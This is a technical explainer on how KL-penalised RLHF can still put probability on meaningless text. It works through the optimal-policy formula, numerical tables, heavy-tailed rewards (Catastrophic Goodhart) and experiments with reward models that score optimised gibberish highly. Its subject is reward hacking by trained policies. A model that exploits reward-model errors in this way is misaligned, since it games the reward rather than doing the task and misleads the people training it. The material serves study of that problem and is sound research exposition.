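# Why KL-regularised RLHF can put probability on meaningless responses, and fixes that use the reference model's support

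## What does the KL penalty in RLHF do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that the second model gives its responses higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

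Most RLHF implementations also subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from a frozen earlier version of itself. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps most output readable by discouraging improbable text, but it does not rule any text out. Some researchers have therefore proposed stricter rules, which exclude text to which the frozen model assigns too low a probability or penalise it much more heavily.

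### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word, a word piece or a symbol. At each step the network computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

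π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every factor in the product is above zero, and so is the product for any string. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI application of RLHF to language models, used a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to continue book excerpts by 24 tokens, which makes about 10¹¹³ possible continuations. Almost all of them are gibberish, and the model gives each one a nonzero probability. Most of these probabilities are extremely small. For example, a token whose logit is 30 below the top one gets less than one part in ten trillion of the probability at that step. A probability is exactly zero only if the computer's arithmetic rounds it to zero or an engineer has added a rule that removes tokens.

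### The three stages

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of the task done well. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used a filtered set of 123,169 Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. A frozen copy of the resulting model commonly serves as the reference model, π_ref. A second copy becomes the initial policy, π, which the rest of the training changes.

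The reward model comes next. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries and trained a network that reads a post and a summary and outputs one number, r(x,y). The usual link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

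If one response scores 2 points higher than another, people should pick it about 88% of the time, and if the scores are equal, they should pick each half the time. Training lowers the average of −log P over the choices that people actually made. The formula uses only differences between scores, so, as Zhao points out, adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Practitioners set the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, while Ziegler and colleagues gave the scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the starting model's own samples.

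In the last stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Both OpenAI projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. The training can lead the policy to produce text unlike anything in the comparisons, where nobody has checked the reward model's scores.

### Why researchers added a penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if the last stage maximised only reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or split it among several if they tie. This holds even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A learned reward adds a further problem, because the top response may score highly because of an error in the reward model.

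The effects of over-optimisation depend on the reward. Ziegler and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which the reward was a classifier's log odds that a text was a positive product review. They report that optimising this reward without a constraint would give incoherent continuations. Lambert describes over-optimised models as producing nonsensical text. His examples include repetition, sudden changes of language, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that reaches a badly wrong answer.

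Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty's strength by training policies with different penalties against an earlier version of their reward model. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted otherwise. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The worse summaries were not necessarily gibberish.

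Both OpenAI papers use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few responses and to keep it near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores can be trusted. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic. They asked people to judge style, such as whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and the reward was not meant to measure whether it made sense.

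### The objective

With the penalty included, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Here E[r(x,y)] is the average reward when the prompts x come from the training set and the policy itself writes the responses y. The divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

with the sum running over all possible responses. It is zero when the two models agree on every response and positive otherwise. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability ratio, the number of times likelier the policy makes a response than the reference model does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 10 nats correspond to a ratio of about 22,000.

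The average weights each response by its probability under the policy, so the penalty is large when the policy often writes something that the reference model would rarely write. A string that the policy never produces contributes nothing. This weighting also makes the penalty easy to estimate by sampling a response from the policy, summing its token log-probabilities under each model, and subtracting the reference model's total from the policy's. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward at the end of the response. The per-token penalties sum to the log ratio for the whole response.

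The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At β = 0.1, the penalty for a response that the policy makes 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does is 0.1 × ln(22,000) ≈ 1 unit of reward, which on their scale is one standard deviation of the scores among the starting model's samples. For the style tasks they set a target divergence instead, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below.

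Some current training omits the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert lists 2026 agent-training recipes that drop it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. For one agent he helped train, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero. Many of these recipes take their reward from a program that checks the answer, which is much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. The penalty still matters most when the reward comes from a model that predicts human preferences.

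### The policy that maximises it

The objective has an exact solution, and Lambert derives it in a few lines. For a fixed prompt, the quantity that the policy averages can be rewritten as

r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = −β log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, which is finite whenever the rewards are bounded, and divide by it:

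π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting π* and averaging over the policy's responses turns the whole objective into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. So the optimal policy is π*, which is the reference model's probability for each response multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A constant added to every reward cancels in the rescaling. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

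The table applies the formula to a made-up prompt with only three possible responses. Its last three columns give the optimal probabilities for three values of β.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 60% | 0 | 34.6% | 14.9% | 0.2% |
| Careful answer | 39% | 1 | 61.1% | 71.5% | 20.8% |
| Odd answer | 1% | 2 | 4.3% | 13.6% | 79.0% |

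At β = 1 the odd answer stays rare despite having the highest reward. At β = 0.2 its factor is exp(10), about 22,000, while the careful answer's is exp(5), about 148. That makes the odd answer more likely than the careful one, even though it is 39 times less likely under the reference model. The optimal policy still gives some other answers. At β = 0.2 its average reward is 1.79 and its penalty is 0.66, for a divergence of 3.31 nats, which leaves an objective of 1.13. A policy that always gave the odd answer would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.92, which leaves 1.08.

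In practice, training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum in their classifier experiment by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, their policies still fell well short of it, and longer training closed most of the gap. At large divergences, the estimate would have required too many samples, because the continuations that dominate the optimum almost never appear in samples from the reference model.

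### A prior updated by reward

Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, which describes how plausible each response is before considering the reward. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, Z(x) is the normalising constant, and π* is the posterior. In their proof, they assume that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r) can be the probability that a response is acceptable. Conditioning the prior on acceptability then gives the optimal policy for β = 1, and other values of β rescale the reward.

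The Bayesian reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the training used to reach it, so a bad response can have two origins. The target itself may give the response a high probability, in which case better optimisation makes things worse. Or the target may be fine and the training may have missed it. The Bayesian reading also allows outright bans, because one can multiply the prior by 1 for permitted text and 0 for forbidden text instead of by a reward factor. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The banned strings get probability zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

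### Two meanings of "support"

In probability theory the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. Lambert describes the optimal policy as moving probability towards high-reward responses while staying inside the reference model's support. This is correct, but for a softmax model the strict support contains every string, so staying inside it excludes nothing. The proposed remedies work with a different set, the thresholded support, which contains the responses whose reference probability is at least some chosen value ε:

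S_ε(x) = { y : π_ref(y|x) ≥ ε }.

Such a threshold has different effects when applied to whole responses and to individual tokens. A sensible reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Two junk tokens with probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ have a joint probability of 10⁻⁹, over a sextillion times higher. Any threshold on whole responses that admitted the sensible reply would therefore admit the junk too. A rule that drops any token with probability below 0.001 would keep the reply and reject the junk, but it applies to each token separately and doesn't account for how small departures add up.

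### What counts as meaningless

Here, a meaningless response is a string that a reader would not accept as language or as a reply to the prompt, such as random tokens or a fluent paragraph unrelated to the question. False answers, rude answers and clumsy summaries still count as meaningful.

Deciding this properly takes a human reader, and readers are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often fall back on perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of a text:

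perplexity(y|x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ),

where T is the number of tokens. The 100-token reply above has a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. The two tokens of junk have a perplexity of about 32,000. Taking the mean removes the direct effect of length that spoils the comparison of whole-response probabilities, and the calculation needs only one pass through a model. Korbak and colleagues name perplexity, with entropy and the frequency of repetitions, as a way to measure the loss of fluency and diversity when training maximises reward alone.

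Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular model, not whether the text is meaningful or good. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from their RLHF-trained models, the log-probability under the supervised model matched the labellers' preferences at most half the time, no better than guessing. The reference model, the trained policy and an unrelated model can each give the same sentence a different perplexity, so a reported value is of little use unless the model is named.

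## Why does the penalty not rule out nonsense?

The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), so every string keeps some probability, and the size of the weights determines whether nonsense is rare or common. A reward model that scores nonsense too highly can make it common. An objective that rewards variety for its own sake can do the same, because most strings are nonsense. If extreme rewards are not rare enough under the reference model, a policy can also raise its average reward without limit while its divergence from the reference model shrinks to zero.

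### When the reward model overrates nonsense

Sort all possible responses to a prompt into sensible and meaningless ones. Let δ be the total probability that the reference model gives to the meaningless ones. Suppose for now that every sensible response has reward 0 and every meaningless one has reward Δ. Reweighting leaves the sensible group with weight 1 − δ and gives the nonsense a weight of δ·exp(Δ/β), so the share of nonsense under the optimal policy is

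m = δ·exp(Δ/β) / (1 − δ + δ·exp(Δ/β)).

The table works this out for a reference model that produces nonsense once in a million responses, with β = 0.1.

| Reward advantage of nonsense (Δ) | exp(Δ/β) | Share of nonsense under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 1.38 | 985,000 | about 50% |
| 2 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The switch happens over a narrow range of rewards, and its position follows from the price of nonsense. A policy whose share of nonsense is m, and which otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, has a divergence of

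KL = m·log(m/δ) + (1 − m)·log((1 − m)/(1 − δ)).

For a policy that writes only nonsense, this comes to log(1/δ), or 13.8 nats when δ is one in a million. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38 units of reward. If nonsense scores more than 1.38 above sensible text, a policy that writes only nonsense beats the reference model on the penalised objective.

The KL penalty on nonsense grows only logarithmically as nonsense becomes rarer in the reference model. Making nonsense a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 nats to the penalty, or 0.69 units of reward at a KL coefficient of 0.1. Even if the reference model gives nonsense a probability of one in a trillion, a reward advantage of 2.76 is enough for nonsense to receive half of the probability after training.

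On the Bradley–Terry scale, an advantage of 1.38 means the reward model predicts that people would prefer the nonsense about 80% of the time. This would be a bad mistake, but the training data may contain little to correct it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a reward model might not generalise well to meaningless text.

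Real rewards vary within each group. The odds of nonsense against sensible text under the optimal policy are then

[δ/(1 − δ)] · [average of exp(r/β) over nonsense] / [average of exp(r/β) over sensible text],

where both averages weight responses by their reference probability. The exponential lets the highest scores dominate. Suppose that 99.9% of the nonsense scores 5 points below sensible text and the remaining 0.1% scores 3 points above it. The overrated strings then have a reference probability of only one in a billion, and the average score of nonsense is about −5. Yet exp(30) is about 10¹³, so the optimal policy gives those few strings more than 99.9% of its probability. A check that random gibberish gets low scores would have missed the problem entirely.

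The exponential also raises the probability of the best sensible responses. If 1% of the reference model's output is sensible text with a reward of 2, one-in-a-million nonsense needs a reward of about 2.92 to match its probability, instead of 1.38. The probability of nonsense therefore depends on how far its reward exceeds that of the best text the reference model writes reasonably often.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the same calculation for pairs of responses:

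π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

The ratio between two responses' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. When the rewards are equal, that ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a defect because it keeps good but unusual answers rare. But it also protects against nonsense, which keeps its original share δ when it has no reward advantage.

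The reference model's probability of producing nonsense may not be as small as one in a million, especially for long responses. Suppose that at each token there is a one-in-a-million chance that the text falls apart and never recovers. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance is about one in a thousand, and the minimum KL divergence needed to produce only nonsense falls to 6.9 nats. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.69 for nonsense is then enough to split the optimal policy's probability evenly between nonsense and sensible responses.

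All of this concerns the optimal policy, which training may not reach. The training algorithm learns only from responses that the policy samples, and a reference model with δ = 10⁻⁶ produces one meaningless response per million samples on average. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) makes a similar point about correct answers to difficult questions, many of which have positive probability but are so improbable that they never appear in a finite sample. A short training run may miss an overrated string for the same reason. But once the policy samples such a string and receives a high reward for it, training makes the policy produce it more often. Training can also reach such strings gradually if slightly broken text already scores a little better than clean text.

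### When nonsense wins by numbers

Some objectives include an entropy regulariser, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The entropy of a policy is H(π) = −Σ π(y|x)·log π(y|x). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states its relation to the KL penalty as a lemma:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y|x)·log π_ref(y|x).

If the reference distribution is uniform over k strings, the last sum is −log k for every policy, so an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, apart from a constant. Xiao and colleagues describe this version of RLHF and call it impractical for language models because k is too large.

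With an entropy bonus of weight 1 and no other penalty, the optimal policy gives each string a probability proportional to exp(r). This is also the target of preference matching (PM), which Xiao and colleagues propose so that a model reproduces the distribution of preferences in the reward model instead of favouring the majority. The formula doesn't include the reference model, so every string has the same weight before the reward is applied, whether or not it makes sense.

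OPT-1.3B, a small language model that Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. The number of 20-token strings is therefore 50,272²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, and its natural logarithm is about 216.5. Let S be the number of sensible strings, and suppose that each scores g points higher than each meaningless one. The odds of nonsense against sense are then about (10⁹⁴/S)·exp(−g), so nonsense takes more than half of the probability unless

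g > 216.5 − log S.

S, the number of sensible strings, is hard to estimate, but a generous guess is enough. If 100 different tokens would keep the text sensible at every step, there are 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ sensible strings, and the required gap is about 124 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 6.9 means that people choose the sensible text 999 times out of 1,000. A gap of 124 corresponds to odds of 10⁵⁴ to one, which no collection of human comparisons could establish. Even if the reward model scored nonsense 50 points below sensible text, the optimal policy would write sensible text only about once in 10³² responses.

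The required gap also grows with length, by 6.2 points per token under the same guess, so a 200-token response needs a gap of more than 1,200. The usual training of a reward model doesn't make its scores spread out this way as responses get longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their unrestricted PM models may have produced unnatural text because there are so many possible strings.

A smaller weight on the entropy bonus reduces the problem. With weight τ, the probabilities are proportional to exp(r/τ), and the required gap is τ times as large. At τ = 0.01, the gap for 20 tokens falls from 124 points to 1.24, which a reward model could plausibly produce. But a one-point difference between two sensible answers then makes the better one exp(100) times as likely, so the policy no longer reproduces a spread of preferences. PM needs a weight of 1, so the number of possible strings still makes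 the required gap 124 points for 20 tokens.

An ordinary reference model prevents nonsense from winning this way because its probabilities sum to one. However many meaningless strings there are, together they have probability δ, and their number appears nowhere in the formula for m. The lemma about entropy shows how the number cancels. Take a policy that spreads its probability evenly over N meaningless strings. Its entropy is log N, about 216 nats if it uses nearly all the 20-token strings. The other term in the lemma is the average of log π_ref over the same strings. Their average reference probability is δ/N, and an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so this term is at most log(δ/N). The two terms together come to at most

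log N + log(δ/N) = log δ.

If the reference model gives nonsense a total probability of δ = 10⁻⁶, a policy that produces only nonsense has a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats from the reference model, whether the nonsense consists of ten strings or 10⁹⁴.

This protection comes from the same unequal weighting that Xiao and colleagues object to. At β = 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty reproduces the reward model's preference between two responses only if the reference model assigns them equal probability. If it gives one a much higher probability for reasons unrelated to people's preferences, that imbalance carries over to the trained policy. A uniform reference distribution would remove the imbalance, but it would have to cover only valid responses to keep protecting against nonsense, and that requires a way to determine which responses are valid.

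### When rewards have a heavy tail

In the first case, switching completely to nonsense produced a KL divergence of log(1/δ) nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that under some reward distributions, a policy can gain unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

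The result depends on how often the reference model's responses get extreme rewards. Let q(t) be the probability that a response from the reference model has a reward above t. The reward is heavy-tailed if q(t) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(a·t)·q(t) grows without limit as t increases, for every a > 0. A power law such as q(t) = t⁻² is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are not.

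The theorem requires a heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean under the reference model. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that the model's choice of tokens is the only source of randomness, both of which are true of ordinary RLHF. Under these conditions, for any reward M, however high, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a policy whose average reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference model is below ε.

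The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high reward t, multiplying the probability of every response that scores above t by the same factor until these responses have total probability m, and scaling the other probabilities down evenly. The divergence is given by the formula from the first case, with q(t) in place of δ. When m is small but much larger than q(t), the divergence is approximately m·log(m/q(t)). The average reward is at least roughly m·t, because the boosted responses all score above t.

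Take a reward that is never below 1 and has q(t) = t⁻² for larger values. Its average under the reference model is 2, and the average among rewards above t is 2t. Now let the policy give these high-reward responses a total probability of 1/√t:

| t | Reference probability of a reward above t | Policy's probability of a reward above t | Policy's average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
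| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 202 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 2,002 | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.01% | 20,002 | 0.0027 |

The average reward increases roughly as 2√t, while the divergence shrinks roughly as 1.5·log(t)/√t. For any fixed β, a larger t therefore always improves the penalised objective, so the objective has no maximum. The normalising sum Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite.

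The proof by Kwa and colleagues uses a probability of c/t instead of 1/√t, where the constant c can be arbitrarily large. This keeps the average reward at c or more in the limit. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/q(t)). A heavy tail means exactly that log(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero. In the t⁻² example with c = 1, the average reward would level off at 4. It grows without limit in the table because the table uses 1/√t, which shrinks more slowly than 1/t.

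The tail doesn't have to be a power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem and gives a related example with Weibull variables, whose probability of exceeding x is exp(−x^θ). Any θ below 1 makes the tail heavy. In the example, a procedure draws n values, then returns the largest with probability c/log n and a random one otherwise. A KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the values stays bounded as n increases, but the average value returned grows at least in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ − 1), which is log n for θ = 1/2.

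High reward in these examples need not mean better responses. Kwa and colleagues split the reward into the true value of a response, V, and an error, X. If V is light-tailed, then as a policy's divergence goes to zero, its average V must return to the reference model's level. The reward can still go to infinity because of errors alone, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. Most of what such a policy writes looks normal. In the last row of the table, 9,999 responses out of 10,000 come from the ordinary part of the reference distribution, and all the extra reward comes from the remaining one. That response is nonsense only if the reward model makes its largest errors on nonsense, which the theorem does not establish.

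With light tails, a small divergence can buy only a small reward. For any λ > 0 at which the average on the right is finite,

average reward under π ≤ [KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λr)]] / λ,

where E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses. For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ limits the gain over the reference model to σ·√(2·KL). With σ = 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.2. In the t⁻² example the same divergence raised it by 2,000. Ten nats are worth at most 4.5 points under the normal distribution.

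Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true value under the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and that the true value has no upper limit. They acknowledge that the two seem not to be independent in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the true value is normally distributed, and the error is zero except on mediocre responses, where it is normal with a larger spread. Both are light-tailed, but nearly all of the very high rewards go to mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher reward stops improving the true value.

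Overrated nonsense is an extreme case of a dependent error. In the two-group example, the reward took only the values 0 and Δ, so it had the lightest possible tails. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference could raise the share of nonsense from one in a million to only about 0.3%, which would gain very little reward. But with β = 0.1 and Δ = 2, the extra reward outweighed the penalty for a divergence of nearly 14 nats, and the optimal policy produced almost entirely nonsense. Light tails mean that a policy must diverge substantially from the reference to gain much reward from nonsense, but a large enough error can still outweigh the KL penalty.

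The theorem on heavy tails strictly applies only to rewards with no upper limit. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so the reward has a maximum and its distribution can't technically be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. A very high maximum makes little difference. If the rewards in the t⁻² example stop at 10,000, the policy in the first row of the table averages 21.7 instead of 21.8, at the same 0.60 nats. A low maximum removes the effect, since no policy can average more than the highest available reward.

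The theorem also shows only that these policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which might allow the true value to rise too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their style tasks. They argue informally that once the average reward is large, a policy with limited KL divergence gains more by letting the quality of its normal responses fall than by exploiting errors less often. The open reward models they tested appeared mostly light-tailed.

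### What the penalty does guarantee

For rewards between 0 and 1, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the optimal policy satisfies

exp(−1/β) ≤ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

This limit holds however wrong the reward model is. At β = 0.1, no response can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, so nonsense that starts at one in a million can reach at most 2.2%. At β = 0.05, the limit rises to about 485 million times, which is too high to constrain the same nonsense.

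Practitioners can bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method called PAR, whose reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a response is better than a reference response. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so it has no heavy tail, and the limit on the ratio applies. But bounding a reward can introduce its own errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

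The penalty completely rules out a response only if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero. Zero multiplied by exp(r/β) is still zero for any finite reward, and a policy that gave such a response any probability would have an infinite KL divergence. Xiao and colleagues use this to show that KL-regularised training can never restore a minority opinion if the reference model gives it no probability. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes how the divergence goes to infinity as a Gaussian reference policy narrows towards a single action, and reports that this makes learning slow and unstable.

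The KL penalty would rule out nonsense if the reference model assigned it zero probability, but a softmax model assigns every string a nonzero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents the fact that the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability as a safeguard against collapse onto a few outputs. In a language model, this property also means that every meaningless string remains possible.

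## Does it happen with real reward models and in training?

The evidence for each of the three routes to nonsense is uneven. Some researchers scored nonsense with a reward model but never trained a policy under a KL penalty to see whether it would produce any. Others trained policies but reported entropy, perplexity or accuracy, which are only indirect measures of whether the text makes sense.

### The tails of two reward models

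Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The researchers scored 30,000 essentially meaningless sequences, each made of 1,024 tokens drawn uniformly at random. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat, a realistic stand-in for a reference model.

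They then compared the scores with known distributions. A normal probability plot shows the sorted scores against the values a normal distribution would give, and a straight line means the two match. An exponential plot does the same for the exponential distribution, which is the border between light and heavy tails. The Hill estimator fits a power law to the largest scores, and its value should stabilise if the tail follows a power law.

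Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normal. The exponential plot curved as expected for a light tail, and the Hill estimator did not stabilise. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens also looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify because they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and an outlier on the exponential plot, but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light tail. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama responses because Llama is a more plausible reference model than a generator of random tokens. They concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails, and that the errors in the rewards probably had light tails too.

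A sample of 16,000 responses gives little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000. The overrated strings in the earlier worked example had a reference probability of one in a billion, so a test like this would almost certainly have missed them. Light tails also don't rule out overrated nonsense, because the trained policy can favour it even when the reward is bounded.

To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the average Llama response, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340, or about 10 nats per token. That is nearly as improbable as tokens picked at random from Llama's vocabulary. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only 0.026 points of average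 reward. A policy with the same divergence could gain far more by writing only responses that score in the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses.

At β = 0.1, a policy that always wrote the sequence would gain 2.6 points of reward but incur a KL penalty of 134 points. It would score higher than Llama on the penalised objective only if β were below about 0.002. Many similar strings could together have a much higher probability than the one the search found, so this calculation does not show how large the penalty would be for nonsense in general.

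### Gibberish with high scores

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, report that a reward model ranked first on a public benchmark scored some optimised gibberish above reference answers from GPT-5. The same model gave random strings low scores, so scoring random strings is a poor way to check whether a reward model overrates nonsense.

But their optimisation had no KL penalty, so in ordinary RLHF the penalty might still outweigh the extra reward, as it does for the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found.

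RLHF also routinely produces a milder kind of broken text, because the software cuts off any response that reaches the length limit, possibly mid-sentence. Lambert warns that if this happens often, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data, and its scores become unpredictable. The usual fix is to score only finished responses and give the others a fixed penalty.

### Preference matching without a restriction

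The best-documented case of a policy writing nonsense comes from an objective without a reference model. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B with unrestricted preference matching (PM), whose optimal policy gives every string a probability proportional to exp(r), and trained the same models with KL RLHF for comparison. They split a public dataset of about 112,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies into 20% for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning with PPO. They then measured perplexity on 12,500 test examples.

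| Model | Perplexity after unrestricted PM | Perplexity after KL RLHF | Perplexity of uniformly random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 2,343.56 | about 7.2 | 50,272 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.15 | 5.48 | 32,000 |

The last column is each model's vocabulary size. The optimal PM policy would have a perplexity close to it, because reward differences of a few points, spread over a hundred or more tokens, barely change the average probability of a token. Neither model reached that perplexity. OPT moved a long way towards random text, while Llama barely moved. Llama's smaller vocabulary means fewer possible strings, but that can't explain the gap between the models, because it only lowers the entropy of random text from 10.8 to 10.4 nats per token.

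The perplexity figures are also hard to interpret, because Xiao and colleagues computed them from the trained policy's own probabilities for its own responses. By this formula, a policy has high perplexity if it chooses evenly among many good replies or if it writes random tokens. PM is designed to reward variety, so Llama's rise from 5.48 to 7.15 could be the intended effect. OPT's value is too high for variety alone to explain. But the formula averages perplexity over responses, so a minority of extreme responses can account for most of the average. If nine responses in ten had a perplexity of 7.2 and the tenth had one of about 23,400, the average would be the same as OPT's. Scoring the responses with a fixed model would have distinguished variety from nonsense better.

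Xiao and colleagues' sample outputs come from Llama, the model with low perplexity. One answer says that birds fly south for the winter because the north has the best climate for them, and then repeats itself. The samples also include a very long run of the word "thank". Neither looks like the random tokens that the counting argument predicts. Repetition is easy to predict, so it has low perplexity and an entropy bonus adds almost nothing to its reward. The counting argument fits the OPT result better than it fits these samples, and the failure in Llama may have another cause.

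In Xiao and colleagues' study, models trained with ordinary KL-regularised RLHF wrote natural text, but the test was mild because the policy stayed fairly close to the reference model. For Llama at β = 0.1, they report a divergence of 0.05 and an average length of 131 tokens. The entropy they report is far too small for whole responses, so the entropy and divergence are apparently averages per token. That makes the divergence about 6.6 nats per response. A policy that wrote only nonsense, of a kind the reference model produces one time in a million, would need a divergence of 13.8 nats.

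### Entropy bonuses in reasoning models

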